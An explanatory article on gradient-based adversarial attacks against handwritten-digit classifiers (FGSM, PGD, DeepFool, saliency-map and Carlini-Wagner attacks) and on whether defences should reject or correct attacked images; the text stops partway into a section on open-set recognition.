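# Gradient-based attacks on handwritten-digit classifiers: rejecting attacked images compared with correcting them by blurring

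## Digit classifiers, adversarial examples and how defences are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it, while a person still reads it correctly. Handwritten digits are the classic small case. Anyone with access to a digit classifier's internals can compute how much to lighten or darken the pixels of a 3 so that the classifier outputs 8. Two possible defences act on the incoming image. The system can detect the alteration and refuse to give a label (rejection), or it can process the image, for instance by blurring it, so that the classifier returns the original digit (correction).

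### From pixels to a label

Researchers usually test attacks and defences on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes (0 to 9). They train a classifier on 60,000 of the images and test it on the other 10,000. Each image is a list of 784 numbers, commonly scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white. The digits are white strokes on a black background, with little grey. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called the images "essentially binary" because each pixel roughly records ink or no ink. They concluded that a classifier should tolerate changes within a range 0.5 wide, such as 0.25 up or down, because people can easily read digits altered that much.

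The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attributes this to how the dataset's makers centred each digit on a larger black grid. Typical attacks leave faint grey on those pixels, so a detector can do well on MNIST by relying on a property that ordinary photographs lack.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a compact network for teaching. One of their test digits, a 7, serves as the example here. Its 784 pixel values first pass through two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image and record how strongly the patch at each position matches each grid. A max-pooling layer then shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small block. A layer of 128 units combines what remains, and a final layer produces ten raw scores, called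 logits, one per digit. The network labelled 98.63% of the test digits correctly. The somewhat deeper network that Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reached 99.5%.

The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. If $Z(x)_i$ is the logit of image $x$ for digit $i$, the probability for that digit is

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

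The ten results sum to one, and the network labels the image as the digit with the largest result. For the 7, it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.9986. A logit of 8.8 for 7 and zero for each of the other nine digits would give that probability, since $e^{8.8}$ is about 6,634 and 6,634 divided by 6,643 is 0.9986.

Softmax has no output for "none of these", so a network given a letter Q or a patch of static still spreads a total probability of one over the ten digits. OpenMax replaces softmax and adds an "unknown" class intended for such inputs.

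### The loss and its gradient

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct digit. For the 7, it is $-\ln 0.9986$, or about 0.0014. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

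An attacker runs the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and lets the pixels vary. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which consists of 784 slopes, one per pixel. If a pixel's slope is 0.2, brightening it by 0.1 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. That is very little, but the attacker can shift every pixel at once in whichever direction raises the loss, and the increases add up.

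Hummel and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel's value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. After a step of 0.15, the network labelled the same 7 as a 1, with probability 0.7069. The correct digit's probability was therefore at most 0.2931, so the loss rose from 0.0014 to at least 1.2.

### How large an alteration is

"Slightly altered" needs a measure, and the literature has three common ones. L0 is the number of pixels changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares, take the square root. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. The same alteration can look small on one measure and large on another:

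| Alteration | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels change by 0.5 each | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.15 each | 784 | 4.2 | 0.15 |

None of the three distance measures matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in their 2016 paper, which used all three. An attack's success rate means little without the size of the alteration. Under FGSM, the network of Hummel and colleagues correctly labelled 97.67% of test digits at an L-infinity limit of 0.02, 84.62% at 0.10, 60.20% at 0.15 and 1.72% at 0.30.

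The attacker's aim also matters. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong digit. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong digit, chosen in advance, which is harder. Using the best of the objective functions they compared on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner needed about three times as much L2 distortion to produce the hardest wrong label for an image as the easiest. A defence tested only against targeted attacks may therefore seem stronger than it would against untargeted ones.

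### Three outcomes for an attacked digit

Suppose an attacker has altered a 3 so that the undefended classifier outputs 8. A defended system may return the correct label, reject the image without labelling it, or return a wrong label, such as 8, which the system's users then act on.

The third outcome is a failure under every scoring rule, but researchers disagree about the second. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, used a rule that counts rejecting an attacked image as a full success. Under this rule, a defence passes on a digit if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every alteration up to a set size, either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly.

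Under that rule, rejection and correction are nearly the same problem. Tramèr proved that a detector effective against all alterations of a digit up to size ε can be turned into a corrector effective up to ε/2, and also proved a converse. If the detector accepts an altered image, the corrector keeps its label. If the detector rejects it, the corrector searches all images within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the original digit is within range and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is within ε of the original, where every accepted label is correct. Nobody can run this search efficiently on a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical defence, but it can be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier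 far more robust than any that existed.

A scoring rule that doesn't penalise rejections can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues gave the example of CCAT, a defence that rejected only 1.82% of ordinary MNIST test digits and scored 75.50% on Tramèr's rule, with alterations of up to 0.4 in L-infinity allowed. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, it rejected some alteration no larger than 0.02. Hummel's undefended network still got 97.67% right under FGSM at that size, so many of those rejections probably discarded digits that a plain classifier would have got right. Chen and colleagues would penalise each rejection, but less heavily as the alteration grows. On the simplest version of their scale, with a limit of 0.4, rejecting an alteration of 0.02 counts as 0.95 of an error and rejecting one of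 0.3 counts as 0.25.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) argues that it is more sensible to reject an image because the classifier's label is likely to be wrong than because somebody tampered with the image, since some attacked images are still labelled correctly.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Defences need to be scored on ordinary digits as well as attacked ones, because a system that rejected every image would never accept a wrong label but would be useless. For a detector, the detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary images it flags.

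Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, built a detector that, at one setting, flagged 94% of FGSM-attacked MNIST digits with a false alarm rate of 3%. On 1,000 digits of each kind, those rates give:

| | Flagged and rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacked digits | 940 | 60 |
| 1,000 ordinary digits | 30 | 970 |

Every attacked image in their test had already fooled the classifier, so the 60 misses are 60 wrong labels accepted.

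An even split between attacked and ordinary digits is convenient for experiments, but attacks may be much rarer in practice. If one digit in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 digits the same detector would catch 94 of the 100 attacked ones and reject 2,997 ordinary ones, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued more generally in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and mistakes under attack do little harm.

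Both rates depend on a threshold. A detector of this kind gives each image a suspicion score, and its operator chooses the score above which the system rejects an image. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary digits. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate across all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the curve in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector of Miller and colleagues had an AUC of 0.992 on this attack.

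A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. If 100 of the 1,000 ordinary digits score higher than every attacked digit and the other 900 score lower, the AUC is 0.9, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the detector catches no attacked digits. For reasons like this, Carlini and Wagner, in the 2017 paper, asked researchers to report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

Neither rate applies to a defence that only corrects images, since it never raises an alarm. The relevant measures are the share of attacked digits that regain their original label and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits after the same processing, which may cause it to misclassify some that it would otherwise have got right.

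### What the attacker knows

All these numbers also depend on what the attacker knows. An uninformed attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, but doesn't know about the defence and so attacks the classifier alone. An informed attacker also knows the defence and searches for an image that defeats both. Carlini and Wagner use the literature's terms for these attackers, "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge" adversaries. The first term is confusing because a zero-knowledge adversary has every weight of the network. The 94% detection rate above comes from a test against uninformed attackers, so it can't be used to predict how the detector would perform against informed ones.

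Security engineers generally assume an informed attacker. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works and only something small and replaceable, such as a key, is secret.

### The disagreement

Some researchers think the system should refuse to classify attacked images. Miller and colleagues pointed out that a correct label serves no legitimate user if the attacker supplied the image or is the only one to receive the answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, do not try to recover a label and leave refused inputs to a fallback such as a human reviewer. Others think the system should recover the digit, because a person can still read it and an honest user may be waiting for the answer. If the system refuses,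 that user goes without the service or someone else has to take the time to step in. A third group argues that neither response provides security unless the classifier and its defence together withstand an attacker who knows about the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes against such an attacker, including one that used a blurring filter, and none withstood the attacks. Carlini and colleagues later called success against an attacker unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum" and saw no justification for studying that case.

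## How gradient-based attacks alter a digit

### The fast gradient sign method on a linear score

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is easiest to follow on a classifier that tells only 3s from 7s and has no hidden layers. It multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the 784 products and a constant $b$, and answers "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i x_i + b$$

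Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The pixels contribute to the score independently, so the attacker can treat them one at a time. To raise the score, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so the total shift is

$$s(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) - s(x) = \varepsilon \sum_{i} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

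where $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and $n$ is the number of pixels. Subtracting the same pattern lowers the score by the same amount, and that is how the attacker turns a 3 into a 7.

With 784 pixels, an ε of 0.25 and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is 0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the logistic formula, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, this shift lowers a 3's probability of being a 3 from 0.88 to 0.5. Any 3 that started with a probability below 0.88 is now classified as a 7.

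Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel is randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift (taking all weights to be 0.01 in size) is 0.25 × 0.01 × √784, or 0.07. An attacker who chooses the signs can produce a shift 28 times as large with the same change per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method, pointed out that this advantage grows with the size of the image. With four times as many pixels and the same average weight, the attacker could produce a shift of 7.84 without changing any pixel by more than 0.25.

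Before clipping, the alteration measures 0.25 in L-infinity and 0.25 × √784 = 7 in L2. Attack programs usually clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, and most MNIST pixels are already at 0 or 1. If half of the 784 changes would push pixels out of that range, clipping removes those changes, which reduces the L2 distortion to just under 5 and roughly halves the shift in the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones at an ε of 0.25. The method is exact for a linear classifier, meaning that no other alteration within the limit does more damage.

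### One step against a neural network

In a network with hidden layers, no single weight belongs to a pixel. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead, which plays the same part for small changes:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct digit. The method is fast because it needs only one pass of backpropagation.

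The formula assumes that the slopes hold over the whole distance ε. If a network's output curved sharply enough, the slopes would be useless after a tiny step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this rarely happens, because designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Carlini and Wagner later found some support for this. As they blended more of the attacked version into each of 1,000 test digits, the wrong digit's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

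Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the MNIST test digits with ε at 0.25. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For that average to be so high, at least three quarters of the maxout network's errors must have had a confidence above 90%, so a system that rejected only low-confidence answers would have accepted most of them.

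In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the same attack cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Training a network on digits with random noise hardly helps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM digits.

### The earlier search for the smallest change

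FGSM was a cheap replacement for a slower attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest alteration $r$, measured in L2, that makes the network output a chosen wrong digit $l$ while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum:

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

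The first term grows with the alteration. The second is the cross-entropy loss for the wrong digit, which falls as the network assigns that digit a higher probability. A large $c$ keeps the alteration small but may leave the label unchanged, while a small $c$ changes the label but distorts the image more than necessary. An outer search therefore tries different values of $c$. For each one, the sum is minimised by L-BFGS, the standard optimisation routine that gives the attack its name, which uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves.

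Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as a root mean square over the pixels; multiplying this by 28 (the square root of 784) gives the L2 distance. They needed an average distortion of 0.058, or 1.6 in L2, to reduce a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to 0% accuracy on its own training digits. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units required 0.065, or 1.8. The most resistant model, a linear classifier whose weights they had constrained to be very small, required 0.14, or 3.9, but it also misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a mean of 0.089 over 900 examples in a replication on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, so these averages depend noticeably on the training and the set-up.

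All of these values are well below the 7 that FGSM produces at an ε of 0.25. Szegedy and colleagues also tested much larger changes by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. A general sensitivity to noise can't explain adversarial examples, because the direction of the change matters much more than its size.

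The drawback was time. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to generate attacked digits continually during training, and an optimisation for every image made that impractical.

### Dropping the sign

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its magnitude, so a pixel whose slope is almost zero moves as far as the most influential pixel. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) introduced the fast gradient value method, which uses the raw gradient instead. The method moves the image along the gradient in growing steps until the predicted label changes, then searches back for the smallest multiple of the gradient that still changes it.

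Suppose 78 pixels in the linear classifier have weights of size 0.1 and the other 706 have negligible weights. The average weight size is still about 0.01, and FGSM at 0.25 still shifts the score by about 1.95 with a perturbation whose L2 norm is 7. The fast gradient value method produces the same shift by changing only the 78 pixels by 0.25 each, which reduces the L2 norm to 2.2.

On MNIST, Rozsa and colleagues found that FGSM altered nearly the whole image, including the background, while their own attack made more concentrated changes. Their attack's largest single-pixel changes were bigger than FGSM's, but its digits scored as more similar to the originals on a measure they had designed to follow human vision. This measure aligns the two images, then compares their brightness, contrast and structure. L-infinity, which measures only the largest change to any pixel, would rank the two attacks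 in the opposite order.

### Many small steps

Another way to improve on FGSM is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, write this basic iterative method as

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x_n, y))\big\}$$

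where $\alpha$ is the step size and the clipping returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the limit. The final image is no further from the original than an FGSM image would be, in L-infinity, but the attack can change course when the slopes change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. "Projected" refers to the clipping. PGD usually starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the original digit, rather than from the digit itself, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result. For MNIST, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start. The paper's main purpose was a different kind of defence, in which the network trains on images that PGD has just attacked.

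Iteration makes the most difference when the attacker wants a particular wrong digit. Carlini and Wagner put no limit on ε for one-step FGSM, but it still produced a randomly chosen wrong digit for only 42% of test images. The iterated version, with steps of 1/256, succeeded for all of them with a smaller maximum change. Iteration also strengthens attacks on a system's ability to answer "unknown". Enevoldsen and colleagues altered small photographs of unfamiliar objects to make them look familiar. The AUC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images fell from 0.83 to 0.12 after one step of 0.07, and to 0.01 after an iterative attack with the same limit.

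These attacks limit only the largest change to any pixel. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that a maximum of 0.3 allows an L2 distortion of up to 8.4 on MNIST. Yet a network trained to withstand pixel changes up to that maximum lost as much accuracy to L2 attacks with about a tenth of that L2 distortion, so robustness under one distance measure doesn't carry over to another.

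### DeepFool

DeepFool is an untargeted attack that looks for the nearest wrong label in L2. It treats the network as if it were linear, with a flat boundary between each pair of classes. For a linear score the shortest route to the boundary runs along the weights, and its length is

$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

In the example where all 784 weights are 0.01 in size, the denominator is 0.28, so a digit with a score of 1.96 is 7 away from the boundary. No attack can improve on FGSM in that case. In the example where nearly all the weight is on 78 pixels, the distance is 2.2.

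Because a real network is nonlinear, the first step usually lands short of or beyond the true boundary. DeepFool recomputes the linear approximation at the new point, steps again, and stops as soon as the label changes. It has no step size to choose and no constant like $c$ to search for. On their MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 distortion of 2.11 for DeepFool.

### The saliency map attack

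The attacks described so far make many small changes across the image. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the saliency map attack (JSMA), which instead limits the number of pixels it changes.

To make the network read a 3 as an 8, the attacker first calculates how brightening each pixel would change the logit for 8 and the sum of the other nine logits. A useful pixel raises the logit for 8 and lowers that sum. Few single pixels do both, so the attack scores pairs by adding their slopes. Suppose one pixel has slopes of 5 for the logit for 8 and 0.1 for the sum of the others, and a second pixel has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but the pair does, with combined slopes of 4.5 and −5.9. Its score is the size of their product, 26.55. The attack turns the best pair fully white, removes both pixels from the search, recalculates every slope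 and repeats until the network outputs 8 or the attack reaches its limit. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs to compare at the first step.

When allowed to change up to 14.5% of the pixels, the attack succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, which covered every combination of original and target digit. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Turning 32 black pixels white gives an L2 distortion of about 5.7 and an L-infinity distortion of 1, the largest possible. Turning white pixels black instead worked only 64.7% of the time. The digits 0, 8 and 9 were easy to produce, while 1 and 7 were very hard, presumably because they contain little ink and the attack only adds it.

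It is less clear than for the other attacks whether people still read the original digit. In the same paper, 184 online participants labelled 1,707 altered digits. They got about 90% right when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. A separate group shown unaltered digits got 95.3% right. Miller and colleagues objected that the participants never had to say whether an image looked tampered with. They also thought that some attacked 3s and 5s were ambiguous enough for "don't know" to be the best answer. Correction has no clear goal for such an image, since it assumes that there is still a definite original digit to recover.

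### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the problem Szegedy and colleagues had posed and changed what the attacker minimises. For a target digit $t$, their L2 attack solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot f(x')$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the other nine. For example, an image of a 3 might have logits of 9 for 3, 2 for 8 and less than 2 for every other digit. With 8 as the target, $f$ starts at 7 and falls to zero as the attack makes the two logits equal.

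The parameter κ sets how far the attack continues after that. With κ at 0, the attack stops when the logit for 8 is barely the highest. With κ at 5, it continues until that logit leads by 5, which makes 8 about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. Higher values require more distortion but produce images whose wrong label is harder to change and that are more likely to fool a second network. At κ = 0, even rounding the pixels to whole grey levels can spoil the attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a step to repair it. A correction method that works on images made at κ = 0 may therefore fail at a higher setting.

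The constant $c$ balances the two terms, much as in the L-BFGS attack. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. When $c$ was above 1, it always succeeded but added more distortion than necessary. A binary search of 20 rounds, with up to 10,000 gradient steps per round, finds a suitable value for each image. To keep pixels in range, the attack rewrites each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $v$, and searches over $v$.

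The most important choice was using logits. When Carlini and Wagner tried the same kind of function on the softmax probabilities, they got the network to classify between 44% and 74% of images as a randomly chosen wrong digit, depending on how they kept the pixels in range. With logits, the attack succeeded on every image. When a network is almost certain of a digit, the probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. In one of their measurements, the gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original digit than at the attacked one, so no single value of $c$ could work throughout the attack. LOTS, an attack by Rozsa, Günther and Boult in *Adversarial Robustness* (2017), also uses the logits and pushes all of them towards a chosen pattern.

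The attack also has versions for the L0 and L-infinity distances. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, finds the altered pixel that contributes least, restores and freezes it, and repeats until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner compared these attacks with the older ones on the first 1,000 MNIST test digits. The table gives the average distortion of successful attacks. Every attack succeeded on every image unless the table shows otherwise.

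| Attack | Measure | Easiest wrong digit | Random wrong digit | Hardest wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.22 | 0.26 (42% succeed) | none succeed |
| Iterated FGSM | L-infinity | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 2.11 | untargeted only | untargeted only |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| JSMA | L0 | 20 | 56 | 180 (98% succeed) |
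| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |

The saliency map attack changed more pixels in Carlini and Wagner's tests than in its original paper, where the average was 32. The original paper used a different network and abandoned any image that needed changes to more than 14.5% of its pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted successes regardless of how many pixels changed. Their new attacks were slower, by a factor of 10 to 100 for L2, but took at most a few minutes per image.

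### The traces they leave

For someone designing a defence, the distance an attack minimises matters mainly because it determines what the altered image looks like.

FGSM, its iterated forms and PGD put a faint grey pattern over the whole image, including the black background. L-BFGS, fast gradient value, DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack also make many faint changes but concentrate them on the pixels that influence the network most. Carlini and Wagner considered almost all of their L2 examples indistinguishable from the originals by eye. Miller and colleagues, who ran the same code, saw "ghost" marks on the digits, many of them horizontal. The saliency map attack instead leaves isolated white pixels scattered on a black background. The L0 Carlini-Wagner attack also changes a few pixels visibly, though it doesn't have to turn them fully white.

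A simple detector can exploit the white pixels. An ordinary MNIST digit is usually one connected white shape, and stray white pixels add extra shapes. Miller and colleagues used the number of separate white regions in each image as a suspicion score and got an AUC of 0.97 against the saliency map attack. Counting white pixels instead gave 0.95. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* had already mentioned a similar measure, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which was always higher in attacked digits than in ordinary ones. A faint haze that never reaches white would not change the number of white regions, so counting them would not detect it.

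Detectors that use a whole layer of the network at once have the opposite weakness. One of Miller and colleagues' detectors scored an AUC of 0.99 against their whole-image gradient attack but 0.94 against the saliency map attack, which changes few pixels and so affects only part of the layer. Modelling the layer's units in pairs raised the AUC against the saliency map attack to 0.99. A high detection rate on one type of attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch the other, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

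### What "FGSM" can mean

Papers use the name "FGSM" for several procedures. The original attack takes one signed step away from the correct digit, while the version Carlini and Wagner tested steps towards a chosen wrong digit. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, gives the formula under the FGSM heading without the sign function, which makes it the fast gradient value method. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, also lists a related method, "Fast Gradient L2", which divides the gradient by its length.

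Miller and colleagues expand FGSM as "fast gradient step method". Their attack picks a random wrong digit as the target for each image and uses a "step size for gradient descent of 0.0005" on MNIST. One signed step of that size would change each pixel by about an eighth of a grey level on the usual scale of 256, and would move the score in the linear example by 0.004. Yet the attack produced 9,762 successful examples from a test set of 10,000 digits, and the alterations were visible.

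They almost certainly took many small steps, although they don't say how many or whether they used the sign. Signed steps of 0.0005 would need at least 200 repetitions to change a pixel by 0.1. Their success rate also suggests many steps. It was at least 97.6% with random targets, while the one-step attack succeeded 42% of the time in Carlini and Wagner's test. They also say that a larger step may carry the image further past the class boundary, which makes sense if the attack repeats until the label changes and then stops. Their detector's 94% detection rate at 3% false alarms therefore applies to an iterated, targeted attack. A single large step at an ε of 0.25 leaves a much heavier pattern, and the same detector might do better or worse against it.

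### Why stopping FGSM proves little

Carlini and Wagner don't accept FGSM as a sufficient test of a defence. One reason, as the table shows, is that its inventors designed it to be fast, and it often misses adversarial examples that other attacks find easily, so a defence tested only with FGSM can look stronger than it is.

The other reason is that a defence can disable FGSM without making the network any safer. The best-known example is defensive distillation, a training method from 2015. During training, the defender divides the logits by a large constant, say 100, and the network compensates by learning to produce logits about 100 times larger. When the defender then removes the division, softmax gives the winning digit a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM changes nothing. L-BFGS and DeepFool stall for the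 same reason, and the saliency map attack also fails. In early tests, defensive distillation had cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

Distillation did not remove the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner ran their own attack, which uses the logits directly, and it succeeded on every image. Distillation raised the average L2 distortion for a random wrong digit only from 1.76 to 2.2. When they undid distillation's scaling of the logits and ran FGSM again, distillation still blocked it, and they said they couldn't explain why.

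In their 2017 study of ten detection schemes, Carlini and Wagner used the L2 attack throughout, leaving out FGSM and the saliency map attack as too weak. Six of the schemes did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even though the attack was not designed to evade them.

### Current practice

Most of the success rates in this section date from 2013 to 2017 and are now mainly of historical interest, because any competent iterated attack defeats an undefended digit classifier. FGSM is still used as a teaching example and as a quick first check of a defence. Failing this check shows that a defence is weak, but passing it is little evidence that the defence would withstand stronger attacks.

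AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, is the usual baseline for testing a classifier that always gives a label. It counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying every logit by 100, as distillation does, has no effect on it. The third looks for the nearest class boundary, like DeepFool. The fourth tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can expose defences that only make the gradient less useful to an attacker. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks photograph classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Researchers still run PGD with many steps and restarts, and they use the Carlini-Wagner attack when they want to find the smallest L2 distortion that fools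 the classifier.

AutoAttack in its standard form searches only for changes that produce a wrong label, so it can't show whether a system with a reject option would have rejected the image. To test rejection or correction by blurring properly, the evaluator has to rewrite the attack to include the defence.

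## The case for rejecting: open-set recognition and OpenMax

### Who would use the correct label

Miller and colleagues based their case for rejection on who receives the label and what they do with it. They described two ways an attacked digit can reach a classifier. An attacker can intercept and alter an image sent by an honest person, or take an image from a private collection, alter it and submit it directly. In the first case, a corrected label is useful if it reaches the sender or another legitimate user, but not if the attacker also intercepts the reply. In the second case, they argued, recovering the original digit has no value because nobody but the attacker wanted an answer.

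This leaves out a common arrangement, in which the attacker supplies the image and somebody else acts on the answer. Suppose a customer deposits a cheque for £300 after altering the 3 so that the bank's software reads an 8. The bank needs the label, and if the software corrected the image, the bank would pay the right amount. Rejecting the image also prevents the overpayment, and it alerts the bank to a possible fraud, whereas silent correction lets the customer try again unnoticed. For that reason, rejection still looks better here, even though the correct label would be useful.

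The argument also depends on Miller and colleagues' assumption that no cryptography protects images in transit. If honest senders signed their images digitally, the receiving system could discard any that had been changed without analyzing their content. Most of the remaining attacks would then come from people who submit their own images, where the case for correction is weakest. The main exception is an attack on a physical object. If someone alters a road sign before an honest driver's camera photographs it, a signature doesn't help, and the driver needs to know what the sign really means.

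Miller and colleagues also noticed that most research assumes the attacker knows the true digit, while a program that alters intercepted images can only infer it from the classifier's answer. If the classifier would have misread the original, changing its answer could accidentally make it right. This matters little on MNIST, where their network misread only 1.9% of ordinary test digits.

### Ambiguous digits and safe fallbacks

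The standard attacks assume a classifier that must always choose one of the known classes. Miller and colleagues objected that a classifier with a reject option can do better if its designer knows what errors and rejections cost. If the classifier's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected cost of accepting it is $1-p$ times the cost of an error. The system should reject the image when

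$$p < 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a rejection}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If a clerk's time costs 1 and a misread digit costs 50, the system should reject any image whose most likely digit has a probability below 0.98. Under this rule, rejection is the better choice for attacked digits that are ambiguous even to people, for almost any values of the two costs.

Many systems also have a safe action to take when they reject an input. In the examples Miller and colleagues gave, a self-driving car pulls over and waits for instructions, a voice-controlled machine goes to sleep, and a hospital takes a new scan instead of diagnosing from a tampered one. The operator can also block the attacker's access. A digit reader would usually scan the page again or ask a person.

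These fallbacks are safe only if they are rare. If an attacker can make a car stop by the roadside at will, the car has a different security problem, and paying a clerk to check thousands of false alarms is expensive. Miller and colleagues recognised that one system may serve both honest users and attackers, and they relied on a low false alarm rate to make rejection practical.

A more basic problem with the cost rule is that it needs a reliable value of $p$, and an attack can make $p$ unreliable, as the maxout network's confident wrong answers to FGSM digits showed. A system that rejects attacked images needs some other sign that an image is unlike those it was trained on.

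### Open-set recognition

A softmax digit classifier is a closed-set system because it assigns every input to one of its ten classes. Open-set recognition requires a system to label digits correctly and to label anything outside its training classes, such as letters or scribbles, as "unknown".

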